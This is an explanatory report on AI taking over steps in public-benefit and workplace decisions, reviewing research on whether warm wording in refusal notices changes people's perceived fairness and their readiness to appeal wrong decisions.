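# Warmth cues and the right to challenge when AI replaces people in institutional decisions

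## Decisions that pass from staff to AI, and the terms needed to judge them

Institutional decisions are those that public agencies, universities and employers make about individual people, such as whether a family gets a benefit, which project a student works on, or who takes the Saturday shift. Staff used to make nearly all of them. AI now does a growing part of the work, from reading an applicant's documents to drafting the ruling on an appeal. It can also write and speak kindly and attentively to every applicant at almost no cost.

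That manner may matter, because research on human officials suggests that people take an unfavourable decision better when they feel fairly treated, and courtesy is part of fair treatment. If kindness has the same effect when an AI decides, it could spare people some distress over correct decisions, but it could also lead them not to challenge wrong ones. Both effects fall on the decision subject, the person whose benefit, assignment or schedule is at stake. To study these effects, researchers first have to define what the AI does and what counts as kindness.

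### Five steps, and AI at each of them

When a parent applies to a state agency for a childcare subsidy, her application depends on five steps. A rule sets who qualifies, for instance families of two below a certain monthly income. The agency collects evidence, in this case a payslip, and applies the rule to it to reach a decision. It then sends her a notice and, if she objects, reviews the decision. Real procedures are messier. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes US unemployment claims, in which the former employer may dispute the worker's account, the official may go back to both of them with questions for weeks, and either side can then appeal to an administrative law judge.

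AI has also reached the writing of rules. ProPublica's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026) described a US Department of Transportation plan to draft federal regulations with AI, which staff saw at a demonstration in December 2025. ProPublica reported that some of the department's rule writers were deeply sceptical. For benefits, the more important task is a routine one, turning published policy into the software that computes eligibility. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested whether language models could do this for food assistance and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. With a plain prompt, the 2024 model GPT-4o got the citizenship and work requirements right but the income and asset limits wrong in every state. It did much better once the researchers supplied the policy documents. Today's models are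 far stronger, but a mistake at this step can still affect far more people than a single caseworker's slip, because the software would apply a wrong income limit to every family seeking benefits.

AI can process the evidence people submit, such as payslips, and help staff ask for what is missing. Michigan's health department scans pay stubs with optical character recognition, which converts images to text, and enters the figures in the case file for staff to verify afterwards, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Magesh and colleagues built a tool for Colorado's labour department that read the worker's and employer's statements, suggested points to follow up and drafted questions for the official to send. Eight officials tested it on real past claims, working sometimes with the tool and sometimes without it. All eight called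 it useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The department's quality reviewers, who did not know which drafts were AI-assisted, showed no clear preference for those drafts. The officials left the AI's draft unchanged 22% of the time and edited it in nearly all the remaining cases.

Accounts of the same system can differ on whether AI replaces staff in making decisions. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes "auto-adjudication" in Kansas's new unemployment system, which lets staff concentrate on cases that need human judgment. StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) presents AI in the same department as helping employees, not replacing them. Both can be true if software settles the simple claims and people handle the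 rest, but software has then still replaced the caseworker for people with simple claims.

Examples at the notice step are more limited. Tech Brew (2024) reported on training material meant to help other states copy New Jersey's work on language access, which uses AI assistants to translate the text of services such as unemployment benefits. The Century Foundation, a think tank, lists eight planned uses of AI in New Hampshire's unemployment office, including communicating programme information to claimants and automatically compiling the records for appeals.

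In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a Google AI tool to process appeals against unemployment decisions (AP, 2026). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that a human referee still holds the hearing. The AI then writes a ruling based on the hearing material and the relevant law, and the ruling takes effect only if the referee signs it. The agency estimates that the AI takes five minutes to draft a ruling and a person takes another 10 to 30 to check it, while a ruling without AI takes between ten minutes and several hours. The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that staff judge correct 90% of the time. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, but the agency says it has fixed these faults. The agency does not need claimants' consent to use the tool. If other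 agencies do the same, a person who challenges an AI's decision could get a ruling written by a second AI and signed by a human.

"AI replaced the caseworker" may mean that software wrote the eligibility code, read the payslip, decided the claim, composed the letter or drafted the answer to the complaint. At any of these points, the AI may only advise, or its output may stand unless someone intervenes. Officials tend to choose the mildest description. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that leaders of the Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress AI would not replace the people who process claims, but it also relays staff reports of incorrect output. An outsider can learn from a signature who is responsible, but very little about how closely that person looked at the decision. Nevada state senator Skip Daly said of the appeals tool, "You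 get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The Roosevelt Institute (2025) surveyed AI tools in state and local government and warned that they can give more responsibility to individual workers while the quality of decisions falls.

Research findings about the decision step may not apply to the notice step, and vice versa. An experiment in which participants learn that "an AI" turned them down is about the decision step, while a study of a chatbot that consoles people after a human refusal is about the notice step.

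### How far this had gone by late 2026

Food assistance is the best-documented case. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. On 30 November 2026, Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* reported that states were spending millions of dollars on AI systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia as buyers and adds that Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for similar technology. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, but the state has not disclosed how often it flags a case by mistake. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported that the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, filed a request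 in late July for records that would settle whether the tool works.

Money drives the purchases. Under President Trump's tax-and-spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or higher will eventually have to cover between 5% and 15% of the cost of SNAP benefits, which the federal government used to pay in full. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. That rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not eligible families whom the state wrongly turned away, who are covered by a separate measure. A state can therefore lower the rate that determines its bill while wrongly refusing more families. This incentive leaves much of the burden of finding wrongful refusals to the families refused. Such refusals were already common under human caseworkers. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect.

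In state claims and call-centre work, the change is mostly in who or what answers first. StateTech reported that, as of 1 September 2026, nearly 90% of users of the Kansas labour department's services completed their business online instead of calling. StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026) reported the same day that an AI assistant at the state's motor vehicle department had helped to cut calls by 20% in some areas. Calls may have fallen because people found what they needed, or because they stopped looking for a person to ask.

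### Four kinds of perceived fairness

A decision can seem fair or unfair in several respects at once. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, use a division into four kinds that the psychologist Jason Colquitt set out in 2001. The parent with the childcare application can illustrate each of them:

- Distributive fairness concerns the outcome. She feels wronged in this sense if a neighbour with the same wage and the same number of children gets the subsidy and she does not.
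- Procedural fairness concerns the way the agency reached the outcome. She may think well of the process if the agency puts every applicant through the same income test and lets her correct a document.
- Interpersonal fairness is how politely and respectfully she feels treated while the agency makes and announces the decision. A letter that hints she tried to cheat would damage it.
- Informational fairness is how fully and truthfully she feels the agency explained the decision. "Your income is above the limit" does less for it than the income figure and the limit themselves.

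The same decision can rate high on one of these four and low on another. A sympathetic phone call that gives no reasons, for example, may rate high on respect and low on information. All four are perceptions, which is why Esch and colleagues speak of perceived fairness, and a person can feel fairly treated on all of them even when the agency has got her income wrong.

### What a warmth cue is

A warmth cue is a feature of wording, voice or manner that signals care or goodwill without changing the decision or the rights attached to it. Examples include the sentence "We know this is hard news" and a gentle tone from a synthetic voice on the telephone. A warmth cue is part of the message and may not produce interpersonal fairness, which is the recipient's perception of how they were treated, because some recipients will find sympathy from a machine hollow or even insulting.

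Among human officials, warmth usually comes with other behaviour. A kind caseworker who refuses a parent's application will probably also explain the refusal, which gives the parent something to check. The caseworker may give the parent voice, the chance to put her case to the decision maker, by asking for her side of the story. The caseworker may also use discretion, for example by accepting a form that came two days late or phoning the parent's employer about an odd figure. Explanation affects informational fairness, voice affects procedural fairness, and discretion can change the outcome itself. If a study finds that people treated by "warm" officials are more content, any of these could be the cause.

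One way to tell whether a kind sentence is only a warmth cue is to delete it and see what the decision subject loses. If she loses a fact, an opportunity or a right, the sentence was more than a warmth cue. "I'm sorry, this must be worrying" is only a warmth cue. "Do call me if anything looks wrong" is more than that, because it gives her a way to report a problem. "Rest assured that we looked at your application with great care" is harder to classify. Its tone is warm, but it also makes a claim about accuracy, and a reader who believes it has less reason to check the figures. Experiments that use such phrases as their warm condition test reassurance along with warmth.

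Esch and colleagues draw on a standard model in which trust rests on ability, integrity and benevolence (the intent to do good). A warmth cue signals benevolence, but it has no bearing on whether the software read a payslip correctly, which is a question of ability. In a human official, benevolence and ability may be connected, since someone who cares about the applicant might check the payslip again. An AI's kind wording can come from a template or a style instruction that has no link to the part of the system that read the document.

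### A misread payslip and four notices

Suppose the parent has one child and the income limit for a family of two is $4,200 a month. Her employer pays her $1,480 every two weeks, or about $3,207 a month, so she qualifies. She uploads a payslip from late February that shows $1,480 for the pay period and $5,920 for the year to date. The AI mistakes the year-to-date figure for her monthly pay and refuses the subsidy.

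The case is invented, and it goes further than officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their food assistance tools do. They describe the tools as aids to caseworkers. But the details of the case are ordinary. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) notes that people can lose benefits they are eligible for over a slight discrepancy in reported income. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, an eligible Michigan woman whom the state denied Medicaid in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. The state reversed the mistake only after months of pushback. Noon is a former bank manager and good with technology, and she still wanted to give up several times.

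The agency could tell the parent about the refusal in any of four ways. The cold closed notice is the barest:

> Our AI system has refused your application for a childcare subsidy. Your monthly income is $5,920. The limit for a family of two is $4,200. The state administrative code sets out the rules on reviews.

The warm closed notice adds only warmth cues:

> Thank you for applying. We know how much a family can depend on childcare, and we are sorry to send you this news. Our AI system has refused your application for a childcare subsidy. Your monthly income is $5,920. The limit for a family of two is $4,200. The state administrative code sets out the rules on reviews. We wish you and your child well.

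The cold open notice drops the kind words and replaces the reference to the code with an appeal route that the parent can use:

> Our AI system has refused your application for a childcare subsidy. Your monthly income is $5,920, and the limit for a family of two is $4,200. You can challenge this decision within 30 days by replying to this letter or calling the number above. A caseworker will check your payslip again and can change the result.

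The warm open notice has both:

> Thank you for applying. We know how much a family can depend on childcare, and we are sorry to send you this news. Our AI system has refused your application for a childcare subsidy because your monthly income of $5,920 is above the $4,200 limit for a family of two. You can challenge this decision by replying to this letter or calling the number above within 30 days. A caseworker will check your payslip again and can change the result. We wish you and your child well.

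All four notices give the same explanation, including the wrong figure, so an attentive parent could spot the mistake in any of them. None offers her a say before the decision or any flexibility in applying the rule. The closed notices omit where and by when to request a review, though they do not deny her right to one. Having to find this out herself lowers contestability, the degree to which she can in practice get someone to re-examine the decision and change it. If she does nothing, her silence may be acceptance, because she judged the refusal fair, or acquiescence, because she was tired, afraid, badly informed or too trusting. Either way, the refusal becomes an uncorrected error once the deadline for a challenge has passed.

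Notices that differ in only one respect make a clean comparison. The cold closed notice and the warm open notice differ in both warmth and openness, so an agency that switched from one to the other and saw its appeals rise or fall could not tell how much of the change came from the kind words.

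## How treatment by human officials affects acceptance and appeals

People accept an unfavourable outcome more readily when they think the process was fair. This is called the fair process effect, and it is why the kind words in the warm notices could change what the parent does. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied the effect since the 1970s in courts, police stops, workplaces and welfare offices. Courteous officials usually also listen and explain, so much of this research resembles a comparison between the cold closed notice and the warm open one.

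### From control over the process to respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker were the first to document the effect. They distinguished process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision maker hears, from decision control, which is the power to shape the outcome directly. Two neighbours who bargain over a fence have both. If they call in a mediator, they give up some process control but can still refuse any deal. In a trial with a lawyer on each side, a judge makes the decision, but the neighbours still influence what the judge hears. If an inquisitor gathers the evidence and then rules, they have neither kind of control.

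In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of three decades of this research, MacCoun (2005) describes how Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and judge several ways of settling them. The descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that the students would not simply pick the system they knew. A strong majority called the adversarial procedure the fairest, although it takes the decision away from the people in dispute. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries whose courts use inquisitorial procedures. People in Asian countries tended to be split between the adversarial procedure and mediation.

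Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by self-interest, since presenting evidence gives a person indirect influence over the result. If that were the whole explanation, warmth cues would have very little effect, because "We are sorry to send you this news" gives the parent no influence over the evidence or the ruling.

In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people also care about their standing in a group, and that they look for signs of it in how the group's authorities behave. *Seeking Justice* (Lens 2009), a study of welfare appeals in New York, draws on Tyler's later research into how citizens judge the police. Politeness signals that a person has high social worth, and rudeness signals the opposite. In Tyler's words, respectful treatment "sends a message about one's standing in a social group". If he is right, courtesy can matter even when it doesn't affect the result,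 and a warmth cue could have some effect even if the person gets no explanation or chance to be heard. But the citizens Tyler studied also wanted other things, including an impartial decision maker who considered their views. Sympathy about the cost of childcare gives the parent no sign that anyone considered the parent's views.

How officials treat people should matter most to those who have just had bad news. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples from laboratories, courts and workplaces. In most of them, a fair process made more difference to people with a poor outcome than to people with a good one, and people who had both a poor outcome and an unfair process reacted worst. The review's table lists studies in which outcome and process combined to affect at least one major measure, so readers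 cannot tell how often other researchers looked for this pattern and failed to find it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld chose not to calculate an average effect size because the studies measured such different things.

People who think a process was fair may still dislike the result. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, surveyed 217 employees. Satisfaction with pay was more closely related to how fair the employees found their raise, while trust in the supervisor and commitment to the employer were more closely related to how fair they found the procedure. A parent who feels well treated might likewise resent the refusal and still trust the agency more than before. That trust could make her readier to ask for a review, or make her think she does not need one.

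### Accepting an award or demanding a trial

As MacCoun acknowledges, satisfaction surveys have a weakness, because people give up nothing by telling an interviewer that a hearing was fair. US court arbitration provides a better test because the people involved had to decide whether to let a ruling stand.

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its crowded courts by sending car accident suits worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, a short, informal hearing that ends in an award. MacCoun, Lind and others evaluated the programme and found that cases took longer to finish and more of them ended in a hearing. Few such suits had ever reached trial, but the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45% under the programme. The officials who designed it had made hearings cheap and underestimated how many people wanted one. When asked about their motives, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling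 their side of the story above winning and above keeping costs down. MacCoun concludes that people chose hearings for something a settlement could not give them.

Either side could reject the arbitrator's award and demand a full trial, so accepting an award meant giving up a challenge. In New Jersey, litigants who thought the hearing was fair were more likely to accept. Lind, Kulik and two colleagues confirmed this in 1993 with pooled data on civil suits in federal district courts in nine states. The standardised path coefficient for perceived fairness was .47, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a difference of .47 standard deviations in acceptance, with the other predictors in the model held constant. The coefficient for the size of the award was .20.

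This gap does not show that process matters more than twice as much as money. The dollar size of an award is only a rough measure of how good it is for the recipient, since $10,000 pleases a plaintiff who hoped for $5,000 and disappoints one who hoped for $50,000. Perceived fairness and the decision to accept are both the litigant's own judgments, which alone tends to make them more strongly correlated. Litigants were also not randomly assigned to hearings they would find fair or unfair. And a hearing that people call fair usually combines respect with neutrality and a chance to speak, so the coefficient of .47 reflects all three together.

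### Separating sensitivity from explanation

The management researcher Jerald Greenberg came closer to isolating the effect of manner in a series of studies on bad news at work. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) followed three factories of one American company for 30 weeks. After the company lost two large contracts, it cut everyone's pay at Plants A and B by 15% for ten weeks to avoid layoffs. Pay at Plant C stayed the same.

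He randomly chose which of the two plants would get the fuller announcement of the cut. In Plant A, the company president met the workers for about 90 minutes, showed them charts of the company's cash flow and said that the cut would apply to everyone there, including the president. The president spent about an hour of the meeting answering questions, expressed regret with each answer and told the workers, "I think of you all as family." In Plant B, a vice president took about 15 minutes to tell the workers that the lost contracts were the reason for the cut and that it would last ten weeks. The vice president did not apologize and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

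Greenberg measured theft as the share of tools, supplies and other stock that the company could not account for. During the ten weeks of the cut, theft averaged 8.9% in Plant B, 5.7% in Plant A and 3.7% in Plant C. The plants did not differ significantly before the cut or after it ended. Twelve of the 13 workers who resigned during the cut worked in Plant B.

The questionnaires are the most direct evidence on acceptance. Workers rated the fairness of their pay on a scale from 20 to 90. In Plant B the average fell from 56.9 before the cut to 40.2 during it. In Plant A it fell only from 61.2 to 59.6, though the pay cut was the same 15%. Theft in Plant A still rose, so workers there did mind the cut to some degree, but most of them do not seem to have considered the lower pay unjust.

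Greenberg acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of the president's sympathy from that of the charts, because the two meetings differed in information, remorse and the speaker's rank. They also differed in length and in how many questions the workers could ask. His check on whether the two announcements had come across differently averaged three questions about how well the employer had explained the pay with one about how much concern the employer had shown for workers' feelings, so it didn't separate explanation from sympathy either. Because there was only one factory in each condition, some unknown difference between the two workforces could also have contributed.

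In *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg (1993) paid participants to do a clerical task in a laboratory. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, the study independently varied whether the pay was fair for the work done, whether the experimenter used a valid method to measure performance, and how sensitively the experimenter treated the participant. Greenberg then recorded how much money people took that was not theirs. Unfair pay led to more theft when the method was poor, and also when the experimenter was insensitive. The experimenter's manner therefore had a separate effect on people with a grievance, which the factory study could not establish. However, Greenberg's experiment measured stealing, which lets people get even without asking anyone to review their pay.

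A third study made the same separation in a workplace and measured acceptance. Greenberg (1994), in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, varied how a company announced the ban to 732 clerical workers. The speakers gave either a lot of information or a little about why the ban was necessary, and showed more or less concern about how it would affect people personally. More information and more concern each raised acceptance, and together they raised it further. Of the research on human authorities described here, this study comes closest to testing a warmth cue, because the ban was the same whatever the speaker's tone. However, the workers filled in their questionnaires immediately after the announcement, and a good impression then may not last once people have to smoke outside in the cold. A smoking ban is also a general rule, so it can't be wrong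 about one person's circumstances in the way a subsidy refusal can if someone misreads a payslip.

Respectful treatment may even make up for an unfair procedure. In *Retaliation in the Workplace*, Skarlicki and Folger (1997) asked workers at a manufacturing plant in the south central United States how fair they found their pay, the formal procedures and their supervisors' treatment of them. Of 240 workers, 167 gave usable answers. Co-workers reported how often each person retaliated, for example by wasting materials, calling in sick when well or deliberately working slowly. Workers who thought their pay unfair retaliated more only if they rated both the procedures and their supervisor's treatment poorly.

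Skarlicki and Folger had expected this, reasoning that people feel less need for formal safeguards when their supervisor is considerate and respects their dignity. Such a supervisor may deserve that confidence if they listen to complaints and fix the problem, and the survey did ask about supervisors' listening and explaining as well as dignity and respect. But a worker who feels less need for safeguards only because her supervisor has a kind manner is less protected than she thinks.

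### Legal claims by dismissed workers

Unlike theft and slow work, a lawsuit is an open challenge. In *The winding road from employee to complainant*, Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000) interviewed 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off, and asked whether they had thought about claiming wrongful termination and whether they had actually done so. Claims correlated most strongly with how people felt their employer had treated them at the time of termination and how much they expected to win.

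A correlation like this could arise because harsh treatment drives people to claim, or because people who have already decided to claim remember the final meeting as harsher than it was. Lind and colleagues addressed the second possibility by interviewing 163 of the workers again four months later. They concluded from the order in which feelings and claims appeared that the feelings caused the claims, which makes the second explanation less likely. However, the follow-up covered only about one in six of the original sample, and MacCoun warns that analyses of this type can mislead when the underlying measurements are unreliable.

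Repeated interviews do less to rule out a common cause of both poor treatment and legal claims. A company that dismisses people illegally may also do it rudely. Its former workers would then report worse treatment and bring more claims, but they would be claiming because they had a case. If such a company taught its managers to be gentle and changed nothing else, the number of claims might hardly fall. If gentleness did reduce claims, some of those it prevented would be valid. Lind and colleagues draw practical lessons on how to manage terminations to avoid wrongful-termination suits. An employer would welcome fewer suits, but a worker who didn't bring a valid claim as a result would lose money.

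The finding about dismissed workers may also apply less well to benefit applicants, because dismissed workers risk less by complaining. Their relationship with the employer is over, while the parent may need the same agency again next month.

### Welfare clients who appeal and those who do not

People in her position can ask for what American welfare law calls a fair hearing. A state hearing officer listens to the client and an agency representative, then issues a written decision. Lens interviewed 59 clients who had received a notice cutting or ending their benefits, usually as a penalty for missing a work-related appointment. Of the 34 who lived in suburban Suffolk County, 20 had appealed and 14 had not. All 25 who lived in New York City had appealed.

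People who appealed had not had colder caseworkers than people who did not, which suggests that cold treatment does not drive people to appeal. Almost everyone in both groups felt that nobody had listened to them, and most could not easily name their caseworker. Clients in Suffolk who wanted to speak to one had to write their request on a form and wait in reception for a written reply. This exchange could go on for days. One client compared talking to a worker to "talking to the wind", and another complained, "They just let computers do the work."

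The 14 people who did not appeal held back mainly because they expected to lose. They knew of their right to a hearing, and they often knew that the agency had made a mistake. "You're not going to win against social services," said one. Some also feared that a worker might retaliate by cutting their benefits. Almost none of them had discussed the decision with anyone, in some cases because they were ashamed to be on welfare.

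The people who appealed had also given up on their caseworkers, but they saw the worker as an opponent and thought they had little left to lose by appealing. A hearing seemed safer than an argument at the counter because they would not have to confront the worker in person. Many assumed the worker would never find out or would not care. Other people had usually encouraged them to appeal, especially fellow clients, who traded advice in waiting rooms and over the phone. One man learned about hearings from a stranger who overheard his dispute over emergency housing. In several cases, the caseworker had suggested the appeal.

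The interviews cannot show how warmth would affect appeals, because hardly any of these clients had experienced it. Appealers and non-appealers met the same coldness, so coldness alone was not enough to make people appeal, but kinder workers might have led to either more or fewer appeals. Lens also did not choose her interviewees at random. She found many of the New York appealers through advocacy organisations, whose clients are likely to be more assertive than most, and her evidence on non-appealers comes from 14 people in one county.

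Lens's comparisons between places suggest that the chance of success strongly affects whether people appeal. In her earlier research, the appeal rate, meaning the share of adverse decisions that people formally challenge, was under 1% in Texas and Wisconsin, 3.5% in New York State outside New York City and as high as 21% in the city. In New York City, 81% of clients who requested a hearing got relief, compared with 43% in Suffolk. Lens thinks clients in Suffolk probably hear about the poor odds from one another and are discouraged from appealing. The city's advocacy groups, or more frequent mistakes by its agency, could also explain some of the difference.

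If Suffolk resembles the rest of the state outside New York City, 1,000 adverse decisions there would lead to roughly 35 appeals, and about 15 clients would get relief. At New York City's rates, the same number of decisions would lead to roughly 210 appeals, and about 170 clients would get relief. Clients in the two places described their caseworkers in much the same way, so a difference in manner is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

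Officials' manner mattered more to clients once they reached the hearing room. Many thought the hearing was fair when the officer was polite and asked both sides real questions. Louise, who had both won and lost, accepted her losses because she could at least "get a word in edgewise". She was treated with respect and also had a proper chance to argue her case. Denise won her hearings but still thought them unfair because the officer had let the agency's representative bully her. These are small illustrations of the fair process effect among people who had already challenged a decision.

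*Contesting the Bureaucracy* (Lens, 2011), which drew on interviews with 79 welfare clients and observation of 215 hearings in a northeastern state, found that many clients appealed to win back some respect as well as money. One of them, Arlene, resented learning from a letter that the agency had closed her case, "which is so cold". She felt that the caseworker had written as if they had no history together. Cowan and Halliday (2003) reported something similar about homeless people in England who asked for an internal review after being refused housing. By Lens's account of their study, some of these applicants wanted to draw attention to their dissatisfaction with the bureaucracy and expose its wrongs. If people appeal partly because officials were cold to them, a warmer letter might remove one of their reasons to appeal without giving them the housing or benefit.

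### Three rival predictions about warmth

This research suggests three ways in which warmth could affect challenges, and they do not all point in the same direction.

Warmth might remove the grievance. *A Transformational Model of Legal-Claiming* (Goldman, Paddock and Cropanzano, 2003) builds on an account of how disputes develop by the legal scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat. A person first recognises that something has harmed her (naming), then holds someone responsible (blaming), and then asks that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). She may stop at any stage. Goldman and colleagues also interviewed 38 employees who had filed discrimination claims, and argue that the right explanation from the other side can stop the process early, because people then see the event as bad luck and no longer look for someone to blame. The workers in Plant A seem to have seen their pay cut this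 way.

If the decision is correct, this would spare people a pointless fight. In the case of the misread payslip, the parent would come to see a plain error as bad luck. MacCoun raises this sort of danger when he asks whether satisfaction with a fair process is sometimes false consciousness. Good treatment can also reduce appeals harmlessly. One man who appealed in New York said that his worker had forced him into a hearing by never letting him explain. Had she listened, she might have corrected the decision, leaving him nothing to appeal. That effect comes from voice, which a sympathetic sentence in a letter does not provide.

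Warmth may instead leave the grievance in place but make a challenge feel disloyal. People may hesitate to file a complaint against someone who has been good to them, particularly if they will have to deal with that person again. The evidence for this is indirect. In research by Joe Soss that Lens cites, most of 25 welfare recipients were unwilling to complain and thought it wiser to appear appreciative and respectful. Lens found that a distant bureaucracy made formal complaints easier, because clients had no relationship left to protect. This suggests that a closer relationship would make them harder. But the clients in these studies mostly feared an angry worker, and reluctance to disappoint a kind one is a different feeling that could be much weaker.

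Warmth could instead encourage appeals by building trust that the agency will listen. *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice* (Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues, 2001) describes a theory that people seldom have enough information to judge directly whether to trust an authority, so they rely on how fairly it treats them. According to the theory, they also give more weight to what they learn first and may not revise an early impression. This fits the non-appealers in Suffolk, who saw no difference between the caseworkers and the hearings. One woman said, "They all side together." If she expected this because her caseworker was cold, a kind caseworker might have led her to expect a fair hearing.

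Trust has the least predictable effect of the three, because the effect depends on what the parent trusts the agency to do. She is more likely to appeal if she trusts it to take an appeal seriously, but less likely to check the figure if she trusts it to have read her payslip correctly. Cropanzano and colleagues point out that people who rely on fair treatment as a shortcut risk being wrong.

A researcher could tell the predictions apart by giving the four notices to people who were wrongly refused, then recording whether they felt wronged and whether they challenged the decision. If warmth removes grievances, people with a warm notice should feel less wronged and challenge less. If it works through loyalty, they should feel just as wronged but still challenge less, and the difference should shrink when the challenge goes to a stranger instead of the official who wrote to them. If it works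 through trust in a fair review, they should challenge more, especially with the open notice, which provides a way to act on that trust. A warm letter might also reassure some people and embolden others, so that the two effects cancel out and the overall appeal rate stays the same.

The appeal rate alone also cannot show whether warmth does harm, because a drop in appeals could mean that people are accepting correct refusals or wrong ones. Greenberg's pay cuts contained no mistake for a review to correct. Lind and colleagues asked workers what they expected to win, but the answers are the workers' own guesses about the strength of their claims. Lens's figures come closest because they record how often clients who appealed got relief, but they don't cover clients who did not appeal. Someone would have to re-examine the decisions in those cases to find out whether they were wrong.

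All three predictions also come from research on human officials. The loyalty prediction depends most on the official being human, because it assumes that the parent has somebody to let down, and she may not feel that she can let down software.

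## How people react when the decision maker is an AI

When an agency hands decisions to software, both the decision maker and the tone change, and either change could affect whether the parent challenges the refusal. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the wording and outcome the same while telling some participants that a person decided and others that an AI did. If the words "our AI system" already change how people react to a refusal, the effect of a kind letter is added to that change.

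### From dehumanising algorithms to mixed results

In early studies, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*) gave people stories about automated decisions that ended badly for the person concerned. The decisions were about loans, promotions, car insurance prices, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Participants worried that the decisions were arbitrary, that the software generalised about people and that the process lacked dignity. But thinking about the automation sometimes made a decision seem less unjust. All the decisions were automated, so the studies cannot show whether people would have taken the same news better from a human.

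Binns and colleagues also tested several ways of explaining a decision, such as listing how much each piece of data counted for or against the person. The style of explanation mattered mainly to participants who could compare several styles. Applicants for a childcare subsidy usually see only one letter, so the style may matter less to them.

Researchers who directly compared human and automated decision makers got conflicting results about which seems fairer. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) cite studies in which people considered humans fairer in criminal justice, healthcare and decisions at work. Esch and colleagues cite others in which algorithms seemed fairer, for instance at assigning warehouse work or selecting university applicants. Both teams cite a 2022 review by Starke and colleagues, who found that which seems fairer depends on the context.

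Reactions depend partly on whether the news is good. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports eleven studies that found people reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person, because a person's approval is easier to take as a reflection of oneself. The difference was smaller for rejections. *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021) reports a full reversal for bad outcomes. Participants found AI less sociable, which counted against it when the outcome was good, but also fairer, which counted in its favour when the outcome was bad.

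### Six experiments on unfavourable decisions

The same two researchers then tested this in six experiments with 2,794 participants, reported in *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024). In the first, 177 students at an Asian university imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Some read that a human resources manager with ten years of experience would settle the dispute, and others read that an AI trained on ten years of personnel data would. Either would use similar past cases, the interns' earlier behaviour and company policy. The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision maker was.

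Students who won the dispute rated the manager and the AI about equally, but those who lost rated the AI 0.72 points higher. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points and the AI's by about 0.89. A second experiment, with 421 American adults and a bonus at stake, had a similar result. People who did not get the bonus rated the AI 0.53 points higher than the manager.

In the next two experiments, 886 people imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The manager or the AI let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. Seeing the AI as fairer raised acceptance only among those who were dismissed. Choi and Chao registered the design and analysis of the second of the two experiments in advance. Its participants came mostly from Europe and Africa, so the pattern is not confined to American survey takers.

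In the fifth experiment, Choi and Chao used a real task and looked for the reason. They had 218 students click on dots as they appeared on a screen, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly assessed the practice round. All the students then learned that they had to do five more rounds, however well they had done. They again considered the AI fairer, and they also saw it as less emotional. Choi and Chao found a statistical path from seeing the decision maker as less emotional, through perceived fairness, to a higher score in the final round. They found no such path through perceived objectivity. However, the students gave these ratings after the final round, so a good score could have made them more generous towards the decision maker.

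Of the six experiments, only this one gave people an actual verdict on something they had done, and the verdict was wrong for anyone who had clicked well. The students had no standard to check it against, and neither does an applicant whose letter gives no figures.

The last experiment tested a possible remedy. It asked 1,092 people to imagine that a manager or an AI had denied them a bonus after consulting the same company manuals. One group also read that AI can copy the biases of the managers whose decisions it learns from. People who hadn't read this saw the AI as fairer than the manager, but among those who had, Choi and Chao found no significant difference and concluded that the AI's advantage had gone.

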